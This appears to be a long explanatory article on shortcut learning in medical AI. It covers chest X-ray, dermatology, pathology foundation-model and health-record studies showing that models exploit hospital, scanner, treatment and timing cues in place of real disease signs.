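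The resulting models did very well on held-out images from the same dataset, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region and were published by the same research team. These models also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and badly on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

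The researchers checked two other possible causes of the gap. One was the network's complexity, but simpler models had the same gap. The other was the Spanish labels, which came from laboratory tests and so could include infected patients whose lungs looked normal. The gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

To find out which cues the models used, the team began with saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influenced a prediction. These often highlighted side markers and image edges. The team then trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 models reliably assigned the redrawn images to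 the opposite class.

Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image raised the model's odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the negative image and lowered them about 280-fold for the positive one. Moving the patient's shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they were in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. Each of these changes in the odds was larger than at least 996 of the 1,000 produced by altering random patches of the same size. These are individual examples, not averages, but they show directly that the models used the markers and the patient's position.

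DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared on external data and some of the rest may depend on shortcuts that work there too. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from any hospital, which helps it predict COVID-19 if men are infected more often everywhere. A model can therefore pass external validation and still rely on something other than the disease. DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how much of the remaining half came from such cues, so their conclusion is partly an inference.

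The University of Washington's Allen School, where the team works, reports that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used these models for care, because they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Developers cannot crop out contrast or sharpness the way they can crop out a side marker. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found a way to test for these cues before training a diagnostic model. They took 46,894 X-rays without abnormal findings, split them at random and changed the sharpness of one half. With no disease to distinguish the halves, a network trained to tell them apart had to rely on sharpness. The researchers trained another network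 on contrast in the same way and called both networks "detectives".

The researchers tested the sharpness and contrast classifiers on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and months. As expected, the classifiers could hardly distinguish the two groups, with AUCs of 0.56 for sharpness and 0.48 for contrast. After the researchers deliberately altered the COVID-positive images, the AUC was 1.00.

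On COVIDx, a widely used public dataset of about 30,000 X-rays, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had been trained to detect COVID-19. On three other collections, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these, from the Valencia region, took its positive patients from the same archive project as DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positives, but its negative patients came from that project too. This suggests that the problem comes from how researchers combine images rather than from the images themselves.

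Zhang and colleagues trained a diagnostic model on COVIDx. Its AUC was 1.00 in the internal test but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three other collections. A model trained on the Henry Ford images scored 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. Anyone choosing between the two by their internal results would have picked the model that did much worse on outside data. Contrast and sharpness were available as cues in COVIDx, and the diagnostic model probably used them, but this is unproven because the sources of COVIDx may differ in other ways too.

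Some developers hope to use artificial X-rays as extra training data. A contrast-based classifier could tell 943 generated images from 1,000 real ones with an AUC of 0.95. If a developer added generated images mainly for a rare disease, a model could learn to use their contrast as a shortcut for identifying that disease.

Researchers still pool image collections despite these warnings. In *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, Alutaibi and Alazmi (2026) combined 11,223 retinal photographs from three public datasets and trained five networks to recognise six eye conditions and healthy eyes. The best network was right 95.5% of the time. The researchers then audited their data and found that nearly all the images of diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) were 1,024 pixels wide, while the others were 512 pixels wide. The rule "1,024 pixels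 means diabetic retinopathy" was correct for 11,221 of the 11,223 images.

All five networks had also found every case of diabetic retinopathy. They could not have used the images' original width directly, because the researchers had resized all images before training, but resizing does not remove the other differences between collections. Even after the researchers had re-rendered every image at the same size, 22 simple measurements of colour and framing, none of them anatomical, identified the source collection with a balanced accuracy of 97%, where chance is 33%. The networks' heat maps had looked medically plausible, but a heat map can highlight the right region even when the network uses the wrong feature in it, as *Mask of Truth* also found for eye photographs.

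Alutaibi and Alazmi rebuilt the dataset from one source, corrected the labels and trained nine networks, which together were right 80.3% of the time. The shortcut doesn't account for the whole difference from the earlier result, because diabetic retinopathy had made up 62.5% of the pooled images but was only 27% of the new test set. They withdrew their original conclusion that a small network outperforms RETFound, a foundation model pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images. A loading error had also reduced RETFound's performance. Nobody edited the images to see whether the networks' answers would change, so the audit proves only that the cue was available. However, the networks very likely used it, since five very different ones had a perfect detection rate.

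### Treatment that shows in the image

The chest drain is the best-known shortcut that comes from medical care. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a public model trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a drain. He then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a visible drain and found one in 80% of cases. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while one with a drain is usually under control, so the model did worse for the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

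However, a worse result in one subgroup does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also analysed the Adelaide hip-fracture model, which had performed no worse under Badgeley and colleagues' matching. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, presumably because these are harder to see. As in Murali and colleagues' experiment, the collapsed lungs without a drain may have been smaller and therefore harder to detect.

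*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more confident that a lung had collapsed when the X-ray showed a drain, even in patients whose lungs had not collapsed. The size of the collapse cannot explain the higher scores in these patients. They may have had other lung problems that resemble a collapse, since doctors don't insert drains without a reason, but together the two findings are strong evidence that models use the drain.

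External validation may not expose a model's reliance on chest drains, because doctors everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. The traces a scanner leaves, by contrast, vary between hospitals. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model relying on common medical practice could generalise well and still be of little use. In an emergency department, for instance, it might miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been given a drain.

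The drain is still a standard test case, and it is still hard to find out which images contain one. The large public dataset CheXpert has no labels for drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) therefore used a separate network, trained to detect drains, and discarded every X-ray on which that network was unsure. The network reached an AUC of 0.84 on a test set of only 60 images. A hospital that wants to know how a model performs on untreated patients may first have to label the drains itself.

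### Ink, scale bars and colour patches

Dermatologists photograph suspicious skin lesions through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope, and the pictures often contain things other than skin, such as the violet ink surgeons use to mark it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and her colleagues at the University of Heidelberg tested how this ink affected a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and made it flag more harmless moles as cancer, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

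Winkler's group also superimposed scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras add to a picture, on images of skin lesions. Physician's Weekly reports that the network's sensitivity hardly changed, but four of the scale bars reduced its specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. Only two scale bars reduced the AUC significantly, from 0.953 to as low as 0.520. With the others, the network apparently still ranked most melanomas above most harmless lesions, but many harmless lesions now scored above the cut-off. Reporting only the AUC would have hidden these false alarms.

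The image of the lesion itself stayed the same in the scale-bar experiment, so the bar must have caused the change in the network's output. The reason is less clear. The network may have learned to associate rulers and ink with melanoma, which would make sense if doctors measure and mark the lesions that worry them. Or it may respond unpredictably to objects it has rarely seen. Only the first explanation is a shortcut, but either could lead to the removal of a harmless mole.

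Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, could separate the two explanations better because they knew the training data. They used 21,804 images from a public archive of skin lesions. A coloured calibration patch appeared next to 46% of the 19,298 harmless lesions but none of the 2,506 cancers. They trained a standard network on these images, then edited the test images by adding patches to some and removing them from others.

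Replacing the patches next to harmless lesions with artificial skin lowered the network's specificity on these images from 99.9% to 78.8%, so it could still recognise most of these lesions without the patch. Adding patches to 361 images of cancers had a much larger effect, lowering sensitivity from 88.6% to 19.1%. The patches did not cover the lesions, and filling the same area with artificial skin had no comparable effect.

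Nauta and colleagues also retrained the network after removing all patches from the training images. This network could not have learned that a patch means a harmless lesion, yet its sensitivity still fell from 83.9% to 51.2% when they added patches to the images of cancers. They suspect that it misclassified these images because the patches were unfamiliar. If so, a similar effect could account for up to 33 of the 70 percentage points that the original network lost, and only the rest is clearly due to the shortcut.

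The patches had also made the original network look better than it was. Its specificity was 75.0% on the full test set but only 53.7% on images without patches, where it raised a false alarm for nearly half of the harmless lesions. Such a network could miss many cancers in a clinic that always placed colour patches next to undiagnosed lesions, while false alarms would be the main problem in a clinic that never used them this way.

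### Predictions that should be impossible

In most of these studies, the images also contained real signs of the disease, so the researchers had to work out how much the model relied on those signs and how much on other cues. Hill and colleagues did not have this problem, because their knee X-rays contained no real sign to find. Their paper, quoted in Medical Independent (2025), describes the networks as "simple ResNet18" models, a small and widely used type, so the result did not require an unusually powerful system. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research project that collects knee images. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. Badgeley and colleagues had found the same for hip X-rays, where the year was the easiest to predict of the eight continuous variables they tried.

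Some of the information the knee models used may come from the patient's body rather than the equipment. *RoentMod* notes that models can accurately estimate a patient's age, sex and body size from a chest X-ray. Beer drinking varies with all three, so part of the beer prediction may rest on real anatomy that is only indirectly connected with diet. Hill argues that the problem goes beyond such cues, and the year of the X-ray supports his view because it is not a property of the patient's body.

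The knee study shows that cues are available and that an ordinary network will find them, but it involved no diagnosis, so no patients were misdiagnosed. It matters as a comparison for more believable results. If the same networks had predicted a future knee operation with an AUC of 0.73, the result would have looked like a modest medical discovery, and the AUC alone would not have shown whether the network had found a sign of joint disease or the year of the X-ray.

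## Do larger models trained on more data avoid shortcuts?

Most of the image models described so far were small by current standards and were trained on one or two datasets. Many developers hope that larger models and more data will solve the problem. If a model is trained on images from hundreds of hospitals, no single scanner should reliably predict a disease. A larger network should also be able to learn complicated signs that a small one misses.

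More images from the same hospitals would leave the correlation between hospital and disease unchanged. Adding images from new sources can help if they weaken that correlation, but they can also create new correlations.

### Adding a second hospital

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding training data from a second hospital, using four public collections of chest X-rays from different hospitals. For each pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one model on the first hospital's images and another on images from both. They tested the two models on new patients from both hospitals, which favoured the second model because it had trained on images from each. They divided these patients into four groups, those with and without the condition at each hospital, and compared the models by worst-group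 accuracy.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%). When the researchers kept the training set at its original size and changed only the mix of images, accuracy fell in 51% of settings. So some of the benefit in the other settings came from having more images.

Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to differences between hospitals in how common each disease was, which made the hospital a useful cue, as in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study. In the MIMIC dataset, 6.8% of images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.3% in the NIH dataset. Using this difference makes a model more accurate for sick MIMIC patients and healthy NIH patients, but less accurate for healthy MIMIC patients and sick NIH patients. The researchers found this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell.

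A simpler explanation for some of the losses is that adding a hospital where a disease is rare could make a model less likely to diagnose it at any hospital. The losses did tend to be larger when the disease was rarer in the added collection. But fewer diagnoses overall would lower accuracy for the sick and raise it for the healthy at both hospitals, and those 37 settings showed a different pattern.

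Extra data almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart but often hurt with pneumonia, although the rates of both varied widely between hospitals. An enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so a model may gain less from identifying which hospital an image came from. This would fit the contrast between Badgeley and colleagues' two hip-fracture models, where the better detector didn't depend on the scanner.

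Networks can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues trained networks on an 8 by 8 pixel patch from the middle of each X-ray, about an eight-hundredth of the image and far from any corner markers. The networks identified the correct hospital out of four 73.0% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They distinguished MIMIC or CheXpert images from NIH or PadChest images 99.6% of the time.

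Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded which hospital an image came from. A simple classifier could use their internal representations to tell any two of the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied no training images. Disease predictions from the same representations were only 70–80% accurate. Still, worst-group accuracy rose in 61 of the 108 settings, so a model can encode the hospital without becoming less accurate as a result.

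One remedy is to discard healthy patients from one hospital until the disease is equally common in both. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had done harm, but the two-hospital model then beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33 of them.

Zech and colleagues had found that a pneumonia model trained on data from two hospitals did no worse at a third hospital than models trained on data from one. The two results are compatible, because average accuracy across all patients can improve while accuracy falls for the patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

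### How a tissue slide reveals its hospital

Pathology offers a better test of whether varied training data helps than two hospitals do, because developers have trained foundation models on slides from very large numbers of patients. A pathologist diagnoses cancer from a thin slice of tissue, stained with dyes and mounted on a glass slide. A scanner photographs the slide, and software cuts the image into small square patches. A foundation model turns each patch into a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, called features. Developers can then train a small classifier on these features for a particular diagnosis, using far fewer labelled slides than training a whole network would require.

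Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so every patch carries visual traces of the medical centre it came from. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that, in a widely used set of lymph-node images, patches from one Dutch centre are visibly more purple than those from another. The scanner seems to contribute a good deal to these differences. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted the features that the model Phikon-v2 produced for patches from five Dutch centres. The three centres that used the same scanner formed a single cluster, and the two that used other scanners each formed their own.

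Foundation models learn these signatures because their training is usually self-supervised. They train without diagnoses and are rewarded for capturing whatever structure recurs in the images, which includes stain colour as well as tissue structure. The model hasn't learned a shortcut at this stage, because there is no label for the colour to correlate with. A shortcut can form later, when someone trains a classifier on the model's features using mostly cancerous slides from one hospital and mostly healthy slides from another.

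### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a measure of whether a model's features reflect the tissue more than the medical centre. For each image patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features, measured by the angle between their feature vectors. Their *robustness index* is the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type, summed over all patches, divided by the number from the same centre. An index above 1 means that patches group more by cancer type than by centre, and an index below 1 means that they group more by centre.

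A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts on both sides of this ratio, although it cannot show which of the two brought the patches together. The later version of the index therefore counts only the neighbours that share one and not the other:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same tissue type from another centre, and OS is the number with another tissue type from the same centre. This version runs from 0, where only the centre matters, to 1, where only the tissue does. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

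| Neighbour | Number |
|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 6 |
| Tumour, another hospital | 1 |
| Normal tissue, hospital A | 2 |
| Normal tissue, another hospital | 1 |

The original index is 7/8, or 0.88, which looks nearly balanced. The later one is 1/3, because the informative neighbours mostly share the hospital.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five centres. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. The same features identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69–83%. This comparison slightly favours identifying the centre, since every patch carries the stain but some lack the tissue detail needed to reveal the cancer type.

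The errors show the medical centre's influence more clearly. When a nearest-neighbour classifier gave a patch the wrong cancer type, the researchers checked which centres the neighbours responsible for the error came from. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

PathoROB, a larger benchmark, uses the later index and draws on four datasets covering 28 tissue and cancer types from 34 medical centres. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports robustness deficits in all 20 models tested. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier using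 these features confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

### Does robustness rise with scale?

Larger models trained on more data are generally better at avoiding shortcuts. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), robustness scores in PathoROB ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.692 with training set size. With about 20 models, this correlation is imprecise (a rough 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 0.9) but unlikely to be due to chance. BIFOLD adds that the most robust models were large models trained on more diverse data and models trained on images together with text. Filiot and colleagues also credit the growing diversity of training data for the robustness of recent large models, whose developers mostly did nothing specific to remove the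 signature.

The exceptions are large, though. Grisi and colleagues calculated the index for 20 pathology models on lymph-node patches from two centres, and also listed how many slides each model had learned from. A selection:

| Model | Slides used in training | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Hibou-L | more than 1 million | 0.01 |
| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 0.02 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.11 |
| UNI2-h | more than 350,000 | 0.52 |
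| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.66 |
| CONCH | 21,400 | 0.66 |
| H0-mini | 6,093 | 0.74 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 0.75 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.81 |
| GenBio-PathFM | about 177,000 | 0.84 |

UNI2-h and Virchow2 improved on their predecessors, UNI and Virchow. But Hibou-L learned from more than a million slides, and its features are still organised almost entirely by centre. CONCH, which learned from images with captions, did far better with a fiftieth as many slides. H0-mini scored higher than H-optimus-0 with less than a tenth of the parameters, but its developers trained it to imitate H-optimus-0, so it is not an independent success for small models. A network trained only on everyday photographs scored 0.56, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly worse than all of them at telling tumour from normal tissue.

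These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of scale, because the models also differ in training method and in the number of laboratories that supplied their slides. A million slides from a few laboratories may contain less variety than a much smaller collection from many laboratories.

The lymph-node images are also an unusually hard test. Filiot and colleagues measured a score of 0.02 for Phikon-v2 on these images, but 0.77 on tissue from the oesophagus. On the lymph-node images, the index counts between 10% and 46% of patches, depending on the model. It leaves out the rest because each one's nearest neighbours all have the same tissue type and centre as the patch itself.

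Grisi and colleagues therefore devised a measure that includes every patch. It compares each patch's average distance to its five nearest SO neighbours with its average distance to its five nearest OS neighbours. This measure ranked the models in almost the same order, but it also shows how many patches are affected. Even for Virchow2, 12.9% of patches were at least as close to different tissue from their own centre as to the same tissue from the other centre. For Hibou-L, the figure was 99.3%.

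More training data may also fail to remove finer signatures, such as those of individual slides. Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven models on nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient and all from the same centre. A classifier used each model's features to tell healthy tissue from several patterns of cancer. For every model, the classifier did at least about 20 percentage points better when its training patches came from the same slide as the test patches. Virchow2 has the same architecture as Virchow and was trained on twice as many slides, but accuracy on a new slide was 47.2% with Virchow2's features and 50.8% with Virchow's. Nine slides are too few to rank the two models, but the result gives no sign that doubling the data helped.

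### Does the signature affect the diagnosis?

A model's features can encode which centre an image came from without its diagnosis depending on that information, just as Brown and colleagues' skin model encoded age with no clear effect on its answers. In Grisi and colleagues' tests, most models' features identified the centre almost perfectly, and the same features distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 93–99% accuracy. In Ebbert and Della Corte's comparison, HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue, had the features that most readily identified the slide and the highest accuracy on new slides.

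To see when the signature does harm, Grisi and colleagues repeated an experiment from PathoROB. They trained simple classifiers on each model's features, using training sets in which the link between centre and tissue type ranged from none to complete. The number of patches from each centre and of each tissue type stayed the same across training sets. They tested the classifiers on balanced sets of patches. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, and it fell further for models with a low robustness index. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between the index and how well a model kept its accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.92 on the three datasets.

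The signature therefore does the most harm when the developer's own training labels correlate with the centre. The experiment's most extreme training sets, in which each tissue type came only from particular centres, are unrealistic. Milder correlations are common, however, because specialist hospitals see sicker patients.

One response is to leave the foundation model unchanged and make the classifier ignore which centre the data came from. De Jong and colleagues doubt that this can work completely. They expect the features that encode the centre to overlap with those that encode disease, because patient populations differ between centres, so removing the centre features would also damage the disease features. Filiot and colleagues instead retrained the foundation models, which raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87.

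### Shortcuts that come from the tumour

Even if the laboratory a slide came from had no effect on a model's predictions, the model could still take shortcuts, because some spurious correlations come from biology. Many developers train models to predict a tumour's molecular *biomarkers*, such as a mutation in a particular gene, from an ordinary stained slide, which would be faster and cheaper than a molecular test. But biomarkers often occur together, so a model can predict one by recognising the visible effects of another.

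In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined this in breast, bowel, lung and endometrial cancer, using data from 8,221 patients. They first measured which biomarkers tended to occur together or exclude each other. They then trained models to predict one biomarker, split the patients by a second, and checked whether the predictions were still as good within each group. If a model recognises the first biomarker itself, the split should make little difference.

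Their main example is bowel cancer. Some bowel tumours have microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. Tumours with MSI often have a mutation in the gene BRAF, while tumours without MSI rarely do. A model can therefore predict the BRAF mutation fairly well by recognising MSI. When the researchers split the patients by MSI status, the AUC for BRAF fell substantially, and the AUC for MSI also fell when they split the patients by BRAF status. Confusing the two could lead to the wrong treatment, as the researchers explain in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. MSI predicts a good response to drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour, whereas doctors treat tumours with the BRAF mutation using drugs that block the mutated protein, combined with other drugs.

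The same problem arises with *grade*, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal a tumour looks under the microscope. Mutations in the gene TP53 are more common in high-grade endometrial tumours, at least in TCGA, the public collection on which the researchers trained their models. They tested two models on TCGA and on a second collection, CPTAC, where the link between grade and mutation is different. Both models used features from TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on about 330,000 slides with their pathology reports. One predicted TP53 alone and the other predicted several biomarkers together. Their AUCs for TP53 were:

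| Patients | TP53 alone | Several biomarkers |
|---|---|---|
| TCGA, all grades | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| TCGA, high grade only | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CPTAC, all grades | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| CPTAC, high grade only | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The first model was barely better than chance among high-grade tumours in the second collection. Predicting several biomarkers together improved performance on new data but did not eliminate the drop. Another of the team's TP53 models scored 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA but 0.36 on those in CPTAC, so it ranked patients in the wrong order more often than not. The researchers attribute the drop to the changed link with grade. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that recognised only grade would score about 0.5 among tumours of the same grade, not 0.36.

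A lower AUC within one grade is also weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. If a TP53 mutation makes a tumour look more abnormal, then grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the real signal. This objection is weaker for BRAF and MSI, because doctors need to know the status of each separately.

One of the journal's reviewers suggested that differences between groups of patients could also have produced the drops. The researchers repeated the breast cancer analysis with white patients only. The AUC for the oestrogen receptor, which helps determine treatment, still fell from 0.85 across all grades to 0.66 among grade 1 tumours, so ethnic differences don't explain the drop.

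Much of the information the models used was already available to the hospital. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that the models were just over 80% accurate for some biomarkers, compared with about 75% for predictions from grade alone. Pathologists determine the grade from the same slide without AI, so the relevant measure of such a model is the roughly five percentage points it adds.

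Dawood and colleagues argue that more data alone cannot fully separate the biomarkers. Models would need examples of nearly every combination, including tumours with the BRAF mutation but no MSI, and biology makes some combinations rare in every hospital. Ten biomarkers, each present or absent, have 1,024 possible combinations. Adding data from more hospitals can break a correlation that comes from one laboratory's stain, but the same biomarkers will occur together at most hospitals.

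Another reviewer asked why an oncologist would accept a prediction that is right 90% of the time when a standard laboratory test can settle the question. The researchers agreed that the models should not replace such tests. They suggested using the models to decide which patients to test first, or for research on old samples with no tissue left to test.

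## Which shortcuts appear in health records and clinical notes?

Health records consist largely of traces of a hospital's procedures, which X-rays and tissue slides carry only as a by-product. A record lists the tests doctors ordered, the drugs they prescribed and the diagnoses they wrote down, alongside measurements of the patient's body. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish entries that come from a clinician's judgment from those that don't. The result of a blood test describes the patient, but the decision to order a test that isn't routine suggests that somebody was worried. A model can learn to predict illness well from this worry without recognising any sign of the illness itself.

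### What the timing of a blood test reveals

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals within one year to predict whether each patient would be alive three years after that year ended. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether the test had been ordered was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. Most of these tests were associated with lower survival, but 22 were associated with higher survival, including some that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

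The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival more accurately for 118 of 174 tests. The white blood cell count, which can rise or fall in serious illness, shows how large the effect can be:

| White blood cell count | Three-year survival |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
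| Abnormally low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they are concerned. Early-morning tests also come mostly from inpatients, which explained only part of the pattern. Each prediction used one type of test plus the patient's age, sex and race, so timing might matter less to a model that had all the results together. But a model that uses the hour of a test would make errors if the hospital changed its laboratory schedule.

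The amount of data in a patient's record can be a cue to how ill the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) reported that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, those in a severely ill category had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could predict patient outcomes from only clinicians' actions and basic patient and hospital details, using billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. A bill shows, for example, that a doctor ordered a blood test for a heart attack, but not the result. From the first day's charges, their model predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records, including results and notes. For readmission within 30 days, the AUCs were 0.71 and 0.77.

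Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe this performance as close to that of the full-record model. For deaths, however, an AUC of 0.89 means the model ranks 11% of pairs of patients wrongly, compared with 5% for the full-record model, so the full record may add a good deal. The comparison is also rough, because the published model came from only two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data. A charge for intensive treatment also reflects both how ill the patient is and what the doctor thinks.

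### How asthma came to look protective

Clinicians' actions can mislead a model even when they aren't among its inputs. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

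The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia was true of the data. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than average. Caruana (2017) notes in a set of slides that people with asthma also often seek care sooner. The model's inputs included a history of asthma but not the intensive care that followed.

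The model therefore estimated the risk of death under the usual care, but the decision to admit a patient depends on the risk at home. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die in intensive care, that 25% would die at home, and that the average for all pneumonia patients is 11%. The model would correctly learn 5%, and a hospital that followed it would send asthmatics home, where five times as many would die. An ordinary held-out test would not expose the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data received intensive care too. External validation would also miss it if other hospitals treated asthmatics the same way.

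The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule about asthma. They could have removed asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma rule too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

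Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They used a model that calculates the log-odds of death as a sum:

log-odds = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for selected pairs of inputs

Each term in the model is a graph that a doctor can inspect, redraw or delete. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no blood urea measurement, probably because doctors skipped the test in patients who looked well.

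Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with chest pain or lung disease also received earlier or more aggressive care, but the graphs cannot confirm this. A graph shows what the model does with an input, and someone with medical knowledge has to work out why. The method therefore mainly catches rules that look wrong. If treatment had made a condition look less dangerous than it was, but not protective, the graph might have seemed plausible.

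### Sepsis alerts

Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saves lives, so hospitals would benefit from a warning before doctors recognise it. Epic Systems, a US supplier of health-record software, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model updates each patient's risk score several times an hour, using inputs that include whether the patient has received antibiotics.

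Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

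Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much of the models' accuracy came from predictions made before doctors had acted. They analysed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan's academic medical center, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They counted the earliest order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which doctors use to assess sepsis) as the first sign of treatment. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

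| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before treatment began, a sepsis flag was about as informative as picking a patient at random. Performance dropped most when the researchers counted only scores from before the blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis.

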